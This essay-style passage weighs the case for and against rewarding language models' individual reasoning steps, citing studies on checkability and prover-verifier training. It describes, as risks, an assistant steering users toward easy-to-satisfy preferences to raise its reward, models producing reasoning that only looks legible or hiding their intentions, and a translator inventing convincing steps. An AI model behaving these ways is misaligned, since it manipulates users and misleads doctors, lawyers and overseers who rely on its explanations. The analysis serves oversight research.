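The main argument for training models on ratings of their reasoning is that people can check the result. Kirchner and colleagues' model trained only to get correct answers was often right, but readers struggled to tell when it was wrong. Extra accuracy is of little use to a doctor or lawyer if it makes the remaining errors harder to find.

Rewarding individual steps may also remove an incentive to manipulate people. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained to maximise its users' total satisfaction over many conversations, which could increase its reward by steering users towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If people instead judge each action by itself, the action is not rewarded for any later change in what users want. This protection depends on people understanding each action well enough to judge it.

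The argument against this training is that rewarding legibility may produce reasoning that only looks legible. A model can learn to write clear steps because they expose its errors or because raters like them, and the text may look much the same either way. Kirchner and colleagues add that pressure on a model's written reasoning could limit its accuracy and encourage it to hide its intentions. Developers would then have made their best evidence of how a model reached an answer less reliable. Uesato and colleagues point out that most of the reasoning may take place inside the network rather than in the text.

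Kim and Lee's split between solver and translator answers part of this objection, because it trains only the explanation and leaves the solver's working alone. The split suits mathematics well, since a proof can be valid even if the translator invented steps the solver never took. Such inventions matter more in medicine. A doctor who reads that a model considered aortic dissection and ruled it out may trust the diagnosis partly for that reason, and that trust would be misplaced if the translator had added the sentence to make the note more convincing.

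Both prover-verifier methods also require a way to tell which answers are correct, because they penalise persuasive wrong ones. School arithmetic has an answer key, but for many treatment decisions and legal memos developers may have to use the raters' approval instead.
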